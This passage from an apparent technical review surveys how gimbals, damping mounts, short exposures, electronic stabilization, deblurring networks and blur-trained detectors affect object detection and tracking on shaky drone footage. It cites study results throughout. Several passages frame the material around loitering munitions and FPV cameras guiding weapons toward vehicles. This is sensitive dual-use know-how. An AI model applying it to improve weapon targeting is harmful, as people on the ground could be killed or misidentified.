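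They also suggest that StrongSORT relied too heavily on appearance, which blur and changes of pose had degraded. A simpler reason may be that StrongSORT compared objects using a network trained to recognize individual people, while many of the objects in DynUAV are vehicles seen from above. That difference could cause poor matches even in sharp frames.

#### Limits of the benchmark

DynUAV does not show how much accuracy a model loses when it moves from smooth footage to footage with violent camera motion. Ye and colleagues tested models before and after fine-tuning them on DynUAV but published only the later results. The earlier ones would have helped measure this loss. Their comparison with other benchmarks does not measure it either, because it leaves out VisDrone and UAVDT. TrackTrack's MOTA was 14.85 points lower on DynUAV than on MOT17, which contains street scenes filmed near the ground.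 The average object in MOT17 fills more than 11 times as much of the picture, so object size could account for much of that difference.

The aircraft was a DJI Mini 4 Pro flying at 80 to 120 meters. Ye and colleagues do not mention a gimbal, but camera drones of this kind normally have one. A working gimbal would have removed much of the shaking, so DynUAV would mainly be a test of rapidly changing views, caused by the flight path and deliberate camera movements, rather than of vibration. None of its videos shows a dive straight at a target.

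### When the tracker steers the aircraft

Tracking errors also coincide with shaking in footage from calmer flights. Shan and Zhang (2026), in *JitTrack*, plotted identity switches in VisDrone against the strength of camera shake and found that many occurred when the camera moved most. This correlation does not show that shake caused the switches, since a drone may also turn more where the scene is crowded. Shan and Zhang announce an analysis of tracking accuracy at different levels of shake, but the paper does not include one.

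Shan and Zhang built a tracker that estimates one shift shared by all the objects it follows and uses it to correct their expected positions. During training, they also moved the objects' boxes the way turning, tilting or rolling the camera would. On VisDrone, its MOTA was 38.4, against 22.8 for the tracker it was based on, though two other drone trackers scored 42.1 and 43.7. Identity switches fell only from 959 to 907. Shan and Zhang warn that a poor detector can lower this count, because a tracker cannot switch the identities of objects it never finds.

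They then let the tracker guide a real quadcopter, a test that recorded video cannot provide. *DeTrack* (2026) explains that most drone benchmarks are passive, meaning the camera follows the same path whatever the tracker does. When a tracker steers the aircraft, one identity switch can turn the camera toward the wrong person and take the right one out of view.

In ten flights, the drone had to follow one person while another repeatedly walked in front of them. The original tracker failed every time because of identity switches, while the new one completed nine flights without any. The difference is large, even for so few trials. The camera shook, but the other person also blocked its view, so the flights do not show that shaking alone caused the original tracker to fail. The drone also carried a laser scanner that helped it locate people, which a simple camera drone would lack.

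### Missing labels for FPV footage

Researchers still film many new tracking collections from commercial camera drones. *Cross-Modal UAV Object Tracking* (2026) used a DJI Matrice 300 and a Mavic 3E, although its flights included rotation, zooming and high winds. In *AE-UAV*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2026) filmed other drones from a flying drone with an event camera, whose pixels respond to changes in brightness within microseconds instead of recording whole frames. The six detectors they tested had the most difficulty with night flights and head-on approaches. A target straight ahead moves little across the image, so it may trigger fewer pixels. This could also be a weakness in a dive, but the targets were drones, not ground vehicles.

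No public collection of footage from fixed FPV cameras appears to come with recognition scores for vehicles or people. *FPV-CRASH* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,052 FPV clips from online compilations, half of which show a crash. Its software finds only the moment of impact, with a median error of 0.33 seconds. The paper lists five other collections filmed from aircraft, intended for collision avoidance, navigation, racing or accident analysis. To measure recognition on the *FPV-CRASH* clips, researchers would first have to label the objects in view, and many clips may contain few vehicles or people.

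## What gimbals, electronic stabilization and short exposures correct

Camera drones film steadily because several measures counter the aircraft's motion. A damping mount and a gimbal hold the camera still, a short exposure limits how far the image can move while the sensor gathers light, and electronic stabilization aligns the frames afterward. An FPV drone with a fixed camera has no gimbal and depends on the other measures, none of which can replace a gimbal.

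### Damping mounts

A damping mount holds the camera on a soft material, such as rubber or foam, that acts as a spring. The mount has a natural frequency, the rate at which the camera bounces after a push. Vibration much faster than this barely reaches the camera, but slower motion, including every turn of the aircraft, passes through. The mount amplifies vibration close to its natural frequency. Dahlin Rodin and colleagues describe a flight test in which a damper greatly reduced a drone's overall vibration but slightly amplified the part caused by the rotors, at about 50 cycles a second, because the damper's natural frequency was about the same.

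Verma, Lafarga and colleagues (2020), in *Active stabilization of unmanned aerial vehicle imaging platform*, measured how vibration affects image quality. They recorded a quadcopter's vibration, which was strongest in hover and peaked at about 180 cycles a second, then reproduced it on a laboratory shaker with a camera fixed rigidly on top. The peak signal-to-noise ratio of the video was 41.4 decibels with the camera still and averaged 25.6 under the hover vibration. At a tenth of that vibration it was 39.3, so a mount that removed 90% of the vibration would recover most of the lost quality. However, this measure compares pictures pixel by pixel, so it also falls when a sharp picture shifts slightly. The test doesn't separate jitter from blur, and it didn't include a detector.

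The same team built an active mount that uses an electromagnetic actuator to counter the vibration measured by an accelerometer. Switching on the control cut acceleration on the shaker by almost 75%. But the team doesn't report image quality or any flights with the active mount. They also measured only straight-line acceleration, although tilting blurs a distant target far more than straight-line motion does.

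Dahlin Rodin and colleagues cite a warning that isolating a gimbal from the airframe with a soft mount may introduce rotation and make the camera point less accurately. Manufacturers' claims are a poor guide to how well a mount works. *Vibration Reduction for Camera Systems Onboard Small Unmanned Aircraft* (Semke, 2019) notes that many systems are advertised as reducing vibration, but few studies have measured whether they do.

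### Gimbals

A gimbal senses the camera's rotation with gyroscopes and counters it with motors. It corrects the large, slow rotations that a damping mount lets through, but it doesn't replace the mount. In one design that Dahlin Rodin and colleagues describe, the motors corrected movement below 5 cycles a second, the gimbal's inertia resisted movement between 5 and 20, and the mount absorbed anything faster.

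If a gimbal kept the example camera from rotating at all while the aircraft turned at 100° per second, the 11-pixel smear would disappear. The blur from sideways flight would remain, because the camera still travels with the aircraft. A gimbal can keep a vehicle in the middle of the frame, but the vehicle still gets larger in the image during a dive, and its visible side still changes as the drone passes.

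Motor power also limits how quickly a gimbal can start to turn the camera, and the gimbal's frame limits how far the camera can turn. Beyond either limit, the camera moves with the aircraft. Dahlin Rodin and colleagues write that small drones most often carry two-axis gimbals, which leave rotation about the third axis uncorrected.

Gašparović and Jurjević (2017), in *Gimbal Influence on the Stability of Exterior Orientation Parameters*, measured how much a quadcopter's camera still moved when mounted on a low-budget gimbal. When they tilted the aircraft by hand by up to 45° with the motors off, the camera's angle had a standard deviation of 0.4° to 0.5°. In outdoor flight, it was 0.9° to 1.7°. A 1.7° change in angle would shift the example camera's picture by 19 pixels.

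These figures describe slow drift in the camera's aim, not shaking within an exposure, because the outdoor pictures were about two seconds apart. The analysis also leaves out the turns between flight lines, which Gašparović and Jurjević call the most challenging maneuvers for a gimbal. They report that the gimbal made the camera six times steadier outdoors, but they seem to have compared the camera's largest range of movement, about 8°, with the 50° range of tilt the flight controller allowed, not the tilt the aircraft actually reached.

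Better gimbals leave much less jitter. In a classification that Dahlin Rodin and colleagues cite, a gimbal is low-performance if its remaining jitter exceeds 250 microradians and high-performance if it is below 25. In the example camera, 250 microradians is 0.16 pixels, but with a 10° field of view it is 1.8 pixels. Zooming in also magnifies aiming errors. *A Modular Dual-Camera Pipeline for Micro-Inspection Using Aerial Robots* (2026) reports that a gimbal's zero position could change each time it was switched on, and that an alignment error of about 45 pixels grew to about 448 pixels at tenfold zoom, or 35% of the picture's width.

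Weight is the main drawback of a gimbal on a small aircraft. Dahlin Rodin and colleagues estimate that 5% more weight shortens a drone's flight time by about 7%. One gimbal in their survey used motors of 109 grams each, so two motors would weigh a quarter as much as the 870-gram racing drone described earlier. A gimbal that sticks out also adds drag, which rises with the square of the airspeed. A loitering munition destroys its gimbal when it attacks, so the buyer pays for a new one with every weapon.

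Some cameras shift the lens or sensor to cancel small movements, which is called optical image stabilization. Like a gimbal, it works before the image forms, so it can prevent blur. But *Artificial Microsaccade Compensation* (Burner, de Croon and Aloimonos, 2025) notes that most such systems target hand shake below 10 cycles a second, which is much slower than rotor vibration.

Sieberth, Wackrow and Chandler write in *Automatic Isolation of Blurred Images from UAV Image Sequences* that stabilization can compensate for small blurs but not for those caused by turns or turbulence. They estimate that the worst pictures in one set from a real drone had roughly 95 pixels of blur, though they had not yet fully calibrated their software's blur estimates against real camera movement. They calculate that forward flight at 11 meters per second, 100 meters up, would cause only 4 pixels of blur with an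 exposure of 1/100 of a second.

### Electronic stabilization

Electronic stabilization works on frames the camera has already recorded. The software estimates how the picture moved from each frame to the next, calculates a smoother path, and shifts, rotates or warps the frames to follow it. This leaves empty strips at the edges, which the software crops away. If a turn smeared a frame by 11 pixels, the smear remains after alignment. The stabilized video can therefore be steady but still alternate between sharp and blurred.

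Burner and colleagues tested this method on a small flapping-wing aircraft that shakes 12 to 20 times a second. Their software estimates the camera's rotation by comparing the brightness of whole frames. It can either smooth the view or hold it fixed until it has to jump to a new direction. Across 14 flights, smoothing reduced the average movement between frames from about 1.1 pixels to between 0.5 and 1, and holding the view fixed reduced it to about 0.2. These figures are for a picture reduced to 320 by 180 pixels. The true motion was larger, because the measure counts only movement at right angles to edges.

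Cropping reduced the picture to 240 by 152 pixels, a loss of 37% of its area. If the example camera's picture were narrowed in the same proportion, its field of view would shrink from 90° to about 74°. If the camera were guiding a weapon, the cropped area could contain a person whose presence should stop the attack. The software also averaged six frames at a time to hide rolling-shutter distortion and other defects, which made the picture about 10% less sharp.

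Other stabilization software did worse on this aircraft. Burner and colleagues report that videos processed with a widely used Adobe program mostly still shook and that nearby objects often seemed to stretch. Some programs use gyroscopes instead of the images to measure the camera's rotation, but the aircraft's motion sensor was too inaccurate in flight for this. It typically registered more than 250° per second when the images indicated 80° to 160°. The sensor and the images agreed when the researchers moved the aircraft smoothly by hand.

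The study shows the video became steadier, but it gives no detection or tracking scores. Most detectors process each frame separately, so they gain little when an object stays in the same place from one frame to the next. They might benefit if the software straightens an object's wobbly outline, but cropping may remove the object and warping may distort its shape.

Tracking should benefit more, because it depends on how far objects move between frames. A tracker can get this benefit without stabilized video by using motion compensation, which nearly halved one tracker's identity switches in the DynUAV tests. Motion compensation doesn't crop the video because it adjusts only the objects' expected positions.

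Other studies had similar results, though mostly on footage from the ground. *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (2026) found that compensation improved tracking on all three collections tested, but only slightly on one. In *Referring Multi-Object Tracking in Moving-Camera Videos via Global Motion Compensation* (2026), the HOTA score for moving objects fell from 36.99 to 32.37 without compensation. Software can then confuse parked and moving cars, because a parked car sweeps across the picture as the camera passes it, while a car driving alongside barely shifts.

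Compensation is harder when the camera changes position, because near objects then shift further in the image than distant ones and no single adjustment fits the whole picture. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *REDBEE*, treated the scene as two flat layers, one for the ground and one for nearer objects. Their drone's software detected moving objects but did not identify them. With two layers and motion-sensor readings, its error rate at 50% recall was 0.341, compared with 0.378 without the sensor readings and 0.437 with only one layer. The test covered only six clips of about ten seconds each.

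Motion compensation also uses computing power that a small drone may lack. *View-Centric Multi-Object Tracking with Homographic Matching in Moving UAV* (2024) notes that matching features in every frame can take a lot of computation, and Shan and Zhang warn that the motion estimate may become unreliable when the camera moves rapidly or irregularly. Motion compensation could therefore fail during hard maneuvers, when tracking depends on it most.

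No published study appears to compare a detector's accuracy on the same drone flight with and without a gimbal, or before and after electronic stabilization. A gimbal very probably helps, because it prevents blur that lowers scores in laboratory tests, but how much it helps is unknown. It is unclear whether electronic stabilization helps a detector.

### Shorter exposures and noise

Shortening the exposure is the simplest way to reduce blur, because it adds no weight. In the turn at 100° per second, going from 1/100 to 1/1000 of a second cuts the blur from 11 pixels to about 1, but the sensor gathers only a tenth of the light.

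Less light means more noise because light reaches the sensor as separate particles, photons, at random moments. If a pixel records *N* photons on average, the count varies by about √*N* from one exposure to the next. That is 3% of the signal for 1,000 photons, but 10% for 100. The electronics add read noise to every reading, however short the exposure. Leaving out a small contribution from the sensor's own heat, the ratio of signal to noise is:

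*signal-to-noise ratio = N ÷ √(N + r²)*

Here *r* is the read noise, in the same units as the photon count. *Robust Scene Inference under Noise-Blur Dual Corruptions* (Goyal, Lalonde and colleagues, 2022) uses the square of this ratio. The table assumes a read noise of 5.

| Photons per pixel in 1/100 of a second | Signal-to-noise ratio at 1/100 (11 pixels of blur) | Signal-to-noise ratio at 1/1000 (1 pixel of blur) |
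|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 31 | 9 |
| 100 | 9 | 1.7 |

In bright light, the shorter exposure still gives a fairly clean picture, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 31. In dim light, it leaves a signal barely stronger than the noise. Raising the sensor's gain brightens the picture but amplifies the noise too. Flying more slowly in poor light, as the survey pilot in Svalbard did, doesn't reduce the blur from rotation.

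The trade-off affects even head-worn cameras. *Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* (2025) calculates that one would need an exposure of 2.6 milliseconds to keep just half of its frames free of blur.

Goyal and colleagues measured how the trade-off between noise and blur affects detection. They simulated dim, moving scenes at four exposures, from short and noisy to long and blurred, and tested the FCOS detector on each. The table below gives its scores under the stricter version of mAP. The first two rows show the result at whichever exposure worked best.

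| Training and test method | REDS | Cityscapes (street scenes from a car) | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean images | 16.4 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Trained on varied exposures | 30.2 | 18.1 | 21.3 |
| Four short exposures combined | 30.8 | 18.5 | 22.2 |
| Four different exposures combined | 36.2 | 21.0 | 24.7 |

No exposure setting made the detector trained on clean images perform well, so a developer can't rely on camera settings alone in dim light. Training on varied exposures helped far more than adjusting the exposure. Denoising the images in software raised the score by at most about half a point, and one denoising neural network lowered it on all three sets.

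Combining different exposures gave the best overall results, but it may suit drones less well. Most objects in drone footage are small, and on REDS the score for small objects fell from 20.3 with the best single exposure to 14.2 with all four combined, although it rose on the other two datasets. Goyal and colleagues also tried real pictures, taken in near darkness by four cameras side by side with exposures of 16 to 100 milliseconds, but they give only sample images. If the camera rotated at 100° per second, even a 20-millisecond exposure would smear the example camera's image by 22 pixels.

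### Global shutters and event cameras

A global-shutter sensor prevents lean and wobble, but not motion blur or changes of view. Each pixel must store its reading until the electronics collect it, which has traditionally made these sensors more expensive or less sensitive to light. The benefit for recognition may be small when motion is gentle, since the detectors tested on simulated pedestrians scored equally well at the 0.5 threshold after training on rolling-shutter pictures. Nobody seems to have measured the benefit under strong vibration.

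Other settings can reduce the distortion only indirectly. Gašparović and Jurjević report eliminating the rolling-shutter effect with good lighting, an exposure of about 1/1000 of a second and slower flight. Of these, only slower flight reduces the lean, according to the skew formula. The short exposure would have made the pictures sharper, which may explain part of the improvement they saw.

Event cameras avoid the exposure trade-off because they report changes in brightness instead of adding up light over a whole exposure, so they have very little motion blur. Burner and colleagues say that recent work favors these cameras for flapping-wing aircraft, but that current systems have been hard to use because they are heavy and need a powerful onboard computer. A detector trained on ordinary photographs also can't use their output directly. *Dual-Exposure Imaging with Events* (2026) combines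 event data with two ordinary pictures, a long exposure with little noise and a short one with little blur.

### When test results no longer apply

In footage from an expensive camera drone, the gimbal has already removed most of the rotation and the mount has removed most of the vibration. A larger sensor may also have allowed a shorter exposure without much noise. A recognition score from that footage reflects both the software and the camera system, so it is weak evidence of how well the same software will work on a cheaper aircraft with a hard-mounted camera and no gimbal.

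Small changes to one aircraft can also make a camera mount amplify vibration that it used to suppress. A lighter camera raises the mount's natural frequency, and a slower propeller lowers the frequency of the vibration, so either change can bring the two frequencies closer together.

In *Active Control of Camera Parameters for Object Detection Algorithms*, Wu and Tsotsos (2017) tested four detection methods and found that their performance depended strongly on light, shutter speed and gain. Changing the exposure limit or gain can therefore invalidate earlier results, even if the recognition software stays the same.

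On many drones, the camera changes its exposure settings automatically. *Camera Exposure Control for Robust Robot Vision with Noise-Aware Image Quality Assessment* (2019) notes that most robot vision systems use either the camera's automatic exposure or a fixed exposure time. With automatic exposure, a drone that passes a test at noon with 1 pixel of blur could have 11 pixels in the same turn at dusk. With a fixed short exposure, the image would stay as sharp but be much noisier. In either case, a daytime test doesn't show how well the software recognizes objects at dusk.

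## Trials of deblurring and blur-aware training on drone images

When a gimbal or a short exposure doesn't prevent blur, the recognition software has to work with blurred frames. Electronic stabilization aligns those frames but does not sharpen them. A developer can deblur the frames before passing them to an ordinary detector, or train one network to restore and detect together. The simplest option is to skip deblurring and train the detector on blurred images. In Sayed and Brostow's laboratory tests, training on blurred images worked well, while deblurring gave mixed results.

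### Why lost detail is hard to restore

*Report on UG2+ Challenge Track 1* (Banerjee, VidalMata and colleagues, 2019) describes a damaged picture *O* as *I* ⊗ *a* + *n*, where *I* is the clean picture, *a* is the damage, such as a blur kernel, and *n* is noise. The operation ⊗ spreads every point of the clean picture into the pattern of the kernel. Deblurring software has to estimate *I* from *O*, usually without knowing the kernel.

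Deblurring is difficult even when the software knows the kernel. After the 11-pixel smear from the earlier example, stripes that kept 64% of their contrast can be restored by dividing by 0.64, but this also makes the noise about 1.6 times stronger. Stripes spaced 12 pixels apart keep only 9%, so restoring them amplifies the noise elevenfold. If the smear erased a pattern completely, the software can only leave it out or guess it.

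Modern deblurring networks are trained on many pairs of blurred and sharp pictures to estimate the detail lost to blur. Their output often looks much better than the blurred original, but it helps recognition only if the estimated detail is correct.

### Enhancing the picture before detection

The UG2+ challenge of 2019 tested whether enhancing video improves recognition. Its footage came from 30 videos shot from fixed-wing drones, 29 from gliders and 136 on the ground. Six teams entered 16 algorithms. The organizers ran each detection entry on the raw frames and passed the output to the same detector, YOLOv3, which they had trained on footage from the collection. The teams could not see the test frames in advance.

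Most entries made almost no difference. The winning team sharpened the images, which raised the detection score by 0.02 percentage points on drone footage and 0.32 on ground footage. But the organizers had chosen such hard test frames that the detector's mAP@0.5 on drone footage was only 0.61% without enhancement, compared with 88.6% on the validation frames. With scores this close to zero, the challenge was a poor test of whether enhancement helps on drone footage.

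The results show that a picture can look worse to a person and still suit a detector better. The company Meitu trained its enhancement network to reduce YOLOv3's detection errors, without requiring the pictures to look natural. The network produced visible artifacts but beat the other entries on some of the hardest measures, by almost 0.9 points on glider footage at an IoU threshold of 0.5. It did poorly on easier measures. It also lowered scores in a separate classification contest, where the software only had to name objects already cut out of the frame.

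The effect also depended on the classifier. On drone footage, several entries improved VGG16, by at most 0.15 points, but none improved ResNet50. On glider footage, only one entry improved VGG16, while most improved ResNet50. A developer who replaces the classifier would therefore need to test the enhancement again.

These results are weak evidence about deblurring itself, because the teams mostly increased resolution, sharpened edges or removed compression and interlacing artifacts. None of the entries that Banerjee and colleagues describe was a network built specifically to remove motion blur.

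In *An Adaptive Deblurring Vehicle Detection Method for High-Speed Moving Drones*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested a deblurring network they call Drone-GAN. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks that train against each other. One restores blurred pictures, and the other learns to distinguish the restored pictures from real sharp ones.

The system restores only the frames that seem blurred. It finds the edges in each frame and calculates their entropy, which is higher when the edges are more varied. Frames that score below 5.5 go through Drone-GAN, and the rest go straight to the detector, CenterNet. This saves time, but a sharp picture of an empty field also has few edges and could score below 5.5.

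On vehicles from VisDrone, Drone-GAN raised mAP from 28.63 to 29.43 out of 100. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 28.83 to 29.50. The score for buses rose the most, from 40.45 to 42.19, while the score for tricycles fell slightly, from 11.38 to 11.18.

The test set contained 998 clear images, 332 with real blur and 280 with simulated blur. Liu and colleagues give only combined scores, so the gain on blurred images may be larger than those scores show. If Drone-GAN changed only the blurred 38% of the images, rough scaling suggests a gain of about 2 points on those. But the sample pictures also show better detection on clear images, which should have bypassed Drone-GAN, so some other difference between the two systems may account for part of the gain.

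### Deblurring video with a diffusion model

Hu, Huang and Ishikawa (2026), in *UAV Video Deblurring via Motion-Aware Diffusion*, report much larger gains. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps to produce a picture. Their method guides this process with the blurred frame and the frames before it, so the result should match the scene.

The software first measures how far the picture moved since the previous frame. It processes frames with strong motion at a higher internal resolution, which preserves more detail but takes longer. It then aligns earlier frames with the current one and gives less weight to areas that do not match. If vibration blurs one frame but not its neighbor, the neighbor can supply real detail that the blurred frame lacks.

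This works less well in a long turn, when all the recent frames may be blurred. Using eight earlier frames, which span about a quarter of a second at 30 frames per second, gave the best results. If the example camera turns at 100° per second, the picture shifts by roughly 300 pixels in that time, so nearly a quarter of the current view is missing from the oldest frame.

The researchers artificially blurred videos from VisDrone and ran the detector RT-DETR on the blurred and restored versions. The table gives RT-DETR's scores out of 100. The middle three rows are for deblurring methods that do not use diffusion.

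| Video given to RT-DETR | Stricter mAP | mAP@0.5 | mAP@0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 21.53 | 45.22 | 16.34 |
| Restored by STFAN | 29.22 | 58.00 | 25.34 |
| Restored by VRT | 31.50 | 60.20 | 27.80 |
| Restored by Shift-Net+ | 33.80 | 63.20 | 29.25 |
| Restored by the diffusion model | 35.12 | 64.70 | 30.80 |

Deblurring greatly improved detection in this test, but diffusion contributed little of the gain. Shift-Net+ achieved 90% of the improvement under the stricter version of mAP. The score at an IoU threshold of 0.75 almost doubled, which suggests that restored edges also helped the detector place its boxes.

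A higher image-quality score did not always mean better detection. Working at a fixed high resolution gave a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 34.5 decibels and a detection score of 32.4. Adapting the resolution to the motion slightly lowered the ratio to 34.2 decibels but raised the detection score to 32.8.

Hu and colleagues did not test an RT-DETR trained on blurred video, so their results cannot show whether deblurring is better than blur-aware training. The table also has no score for the original sharp video, so it does not show how much of the lost accuracy the software recovered.

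### Restoration inside the detector

A detector converts an image into features, which are numerical maps of edges, textures and larger shapes, and uses them to find objects. Researchers can therefore train it to produce similar features from blurred and sharp images without making a deblurred picture that looks good to people.

*DREB-Net* uses this approach. During training, the blurred image goes through a detection branch and a restoration branch. The restoration branch tries to reproduce the sharp original, and training penalizes it for differences in pixel values and structure. The network then mixes the early features of the two branches:

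*combined feature = w × detection feature + (1 − w) × restoration feature*

The network learns to set the weight *w*, between 0 and 1, based on the image. Another component splits early features into striped patterns with different spacings and learns how much to strengthen or weaken each one without shifting it.

Halfway through training, the researchers remove the later part of the restoration branch, which produces the sharp image. They keep the early part because the detector depends on its features. In use, the network outputs only bounding boxes and classes. The model used for detection is 19.0 megabytes, compared with 30.3 megabytes if it included the complete restoration branch.

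The next table shows how each component affected mAP@0.5 on artificially blurred images from VisDrone.

| Components added to the baseline | mAP@0.5 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.283 |
| Restoration branch | 0.304 |
| Frequency adjustment | 0.304 |
| Restoration branch and frequency adjustment | 0.323 |
| Restoration branch and learned mixing | 0.334 |
| All three | 0.344 |

The restoration branch by itself helped no more than the frequency adjustment, and mixing the features well added more than either. The comparison does not include a version with the same two branches but no penalty for poor restoration, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from learning to restore and how much from having a second set of features.

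Average precision rose most for people, from 0.118 to 0.213, though that is still a very low score. It rose from 0.186 to 0.226 for trucks and from 0.314 to 0.337 for buses. The larger gain for people fits the laboratory tests, where blur did the most harm when objects were small relative to its length.

The researchers also retrained 11 existing detectors on the blurred images. The best, CentripetalNet, scored 0.291, and CenterNet scored 0.274. Because every detector was trained on blurred images, the comparison ranks remedies for blur, but it does not measure how much accuracy blur removes because it includes no scores on the sharp originals.

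The full network processed about 12 frames per second on workstation graphics hardware, less than half CenterNet's speed. A smaller version ran at about 32 frames per second and still scored 0.320. The three added components increased the calculations per image by only about 7%, so restoration does not seem to be the main reason the full network is slow. The smaller version kept these components and left out another set of blocks in the detection branch.

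### Comparing the strategies on the same images

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Blur-Robust Detection via Feature Restoration*, compared all three strategies on infrared images of flying drones. They created 30,000 pairs of sharp and artificially blurred images and used 3,000 for testing. They also collected 4,118 images with real blur, which they used only for testing.

Their own network, JFD3, processes a sharp image and its blurred copy side by side during training. Training penalizes differences between the features of the two images, so the network learns to extract from the blurred image the features it would extract from the sharp one. In use, it receives only the blurred image. The restoration components add 0.02 million parameters to a detector of about 3.5 million.

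The researchers retrained every method on the artificially blurred images and timed it on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card. DeepRFT, shown in the middle rows, was the most accurate of the four deblurring networks they placed before a detector.

| Method | mAP@0.5, artificial blur | mAP@0.5, real blur | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR trained on blurred images | 0.716 | 0.480 | 50.2 |
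| D-FINE trained on blurred images | 0.722 | 0.514 | 45.8 |
| DeepRFT, then RT-DETR | 0.673 | 0.419 | 9.6 |
| DeepRFT, then D-FINE | 0.660 | 0.437 | 9.7 |
| *DREB-Net* | 0.710 | 0.520 | 10.9 |
| JFD3 | 0.767 | 0.623 | 25.7 |

A detector trained on blurred images was more accurate than one run on deblurred images, and about five times as fast. Detection was far less accurate with other deblurring networks. After deblurring with one called MDT, RT-DETR scored only 0.195 on artificial blur. Even JFD3's accuracy fell from 0.763 to 0.703 when DeepRFT processed the images first.

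Deblurring can still greatly improve the score of a detector trained only on sharp images. One such detector scored 0.007 on blurred images, but 0.660 when DeepRFT deblurred them first. The near-total failure without deblurring is surprising because the test set included mild blur, so another study should confirm it. If it is correct, deblurring may be useful to someone who cannot retrain the detector, for instance because its supplier keeps the model closed.

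Training restoration and detection together gave less consistent gains. On real blur, *DREB-Net* scored only 0.006 higher than D-FINE and ran at a quarter of its speed, while JFD3 scored 0.109 higher. The gain therefore depends on how the joint network is designed, and no independent team has yet confirmed the JFD3 result.

The study's figures are also inconsistent. JFD3 scored 0.562, 0.672 and 0.767 on images grouped from severe to mild blur, while DeepRFT followed by RT-DETR scored 0.542, 0.664 and 0.772. JFD3 is at most 0.02 ahead at any level of blur, but 0.094 ahead over the whole test set. Its overall score of 0.767 also equals its score on mild blur alone, which makes little sense if it scored much lower on more severe blur. The size of its advantage over separate deblurring is therefore uncertain.

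The finding that detectors trained on blurred images outperform deblurring as a separate step is better supported, because it holds for both detectors and for both artificial and real blur. But all the targets were drones, often small and faint against the background, and the test did not measure how well the detectors distinguish one ground vehicle from another.

### From artificial blur to real blur

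Most of these results come from tests on artificially blurred images, including all the drone detection scores from the diffusion model and the main tests of *DREB-Net*. Drone-GAN's test set included both real and artificial blur, but the published scores do not separate the two.

RT-DETR scored 33% lower on the real infrared images than on the artificially blurred ones, and JFD3 scored 19% lower. These drops give some idea of how well training on artificial blur carries over to real images, but the real images may also have been harder for other reasons, such as smaller targets or more confusing backgrounds.

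Inaccuracies in the simulated blur could explain part of the drop. Wang and colleagues simulated camera motion along straight lines. If they took the real images with an uncooled thermal camera, the blur in those images would have had fading tails, unlike the even streaks the detectors were trained on.

For ordinary cameras, *DREB-Net* includes tests on six drone videos with real blur, in which the researchers scored only cars. The network beat CenterNet in every video, by 0.066 to 0.119 in mAP@0.5. Its lead on artificially blurred cars was 0.097, so the advantage seems to carry over to real blur. However, the sample is small, the researchers chose the videos themselves, and poor light and long distance also affected some of them.

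Truong, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *SlimDeblurGAN-Based Motion Deblurring and Marker Detection for Autonomous Drone Landing*, used 2,991 frames from six videos of drones descending toward a ground marker fast enough to cause real blur. Deblurring these frames before detection worked better than detection alone. The method's recall exceeded an earlier system's by about 12 percentage points on real blur and 2 on artificial blur.

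This is the only one of the tests in which a drone descended toward the object it had to find. But the marker had a fixed, high-contrast design and the researchers trained both networks on pictures of it, so it was much easier to restore than an unfamiliar vehicle would be.

### Delay on the aircraft

One objection to deblurring is that the aircraft keeps moving while the software runs. DeepRFT and RT-DETR together took about 104 milliseconds per infrared image on the RTX 3090, during which a drone diving at 30 meters per second travels about 3 meters. The slowest deblurring network in the same study took about ten seconds per image.

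Turning causes a larger error than forward flight. At 12 frames per second, the result for a frame arrives about 86 milliseconds after the software receives it. If the example camera turns at 100° per second, the picture shifts by almost 100 pixels in that time. A vehicle 60 meters away is 43 pixels wide, so its box would no longer overlap it. Motion readings could correct the box's position, but they would not help if the result arrived too late for the operator to act on.

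The diffusion model took 40 milliseconds per frame, using eight earlier frames, before the detector started. Hu and colleagues do not state which hardware they used for this timing, though they trained the model on eight Nvidia A100 data-center cards. Processing time also rises with motion because the software uses higher internal resolutions when motion is stronger. In tests at fixed resolutions, it ranged from 20 milliseconds at the lowest to 45 at the highest. The delay would therefore be longest in a hard turn, when the view changes fastest.

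JFD3 processed nearly 26 images per second on a desktop computer, but the graphics card drew 120 watts. A small drone can carry only a limited battery and computer, so desktop speeds are a poor guide to how fast a method would run on board.

However, smaller networks can reduce the delay enough for some uses. Truong and colleagues shrank an existing deblurring network, DeblurGAN, by repeatedly removing the parts that contributed least and retraining it each time. This cut the image-producing part of the network from 11.4 million to 1.6 million parameters. On a Jetson TX2, a small computer suitable for drones, deblurring took about 18 milliseconds per image and detection about 31. The two steps together ran at 20.3 images per second. A drone flying at 30 meters per second would travel about half a meter during the deblurring step.

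A deblurring network can also be too small to help. Another compact version of DeblurGAN, built on the lightweight network MobileNet, made marker detection worse than it was without deblurring.

Training an existing detector on blurred images adds no computation in flight, because the detector's size and speed stay the same. Running a deblurring program on the aircraft adds a delay, so it is worthwhile only if it is sufficiently more accurate than using a blur-trained detector. In the infrared tests, deblurring was slower and less accurate.

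### The risk of invented detail

Faster computers can solve the problem of delay, but invented detail is harder to rule out because several different sharp pictures can produce the same blurred one.

In the earlier example, an 11-pixel smear blends the wheels of a vehicle 60 meters away into its bodywork. A restoration network trained mostly on city traffic might draw wheels there even on a tracked vehicle. A network trained on many military vehicles might add military features to a farm machine. In either case, the detector would receive a sharp image of the wrong kind of vehicle.

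This risk is greatest for generative methods. A GAN learns to produce pictures that pass as real, and a diffusion model learns to produce pictures like those in its training set. Both tend to produce plausible detail rather than a gray smear. An operator has no reason to doubt a vehicle that looks plausible, whereas artifacts from older methods often look wrong to a person, as Meitu's did in the UG2+ challenge.

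Developers can reduce the risk that deblurring invents detail. Drone-GAN adds its changes to the original picture instead of generating a new one, and its training penalizes differences from the true sharp image. The diffusion model takes detail from neighboring frames, where the camera may have recorded it. These measures make large inventions less likely, but they cannot recover detail that blur removed from every frame.

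*DREB-Net* and JFD3 do not produce a restored frame in use, so they cannot show anyone invented detail. Training them for detection favors features that help tell objects apart, but those features can still be wrong, and a person cannot inspect them as easily as a restored frame.

Truong and colleagues reported that training directly on blurred images helped their detector find more markers but made it worse at telling the marker from similar objects. If the same happens with vehicles, blur-aware training could reduce misses but increase false identifications. Whether or not another network has deblurred the image first, a detector has only the remaining detail to work from.

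### False detections and confidence

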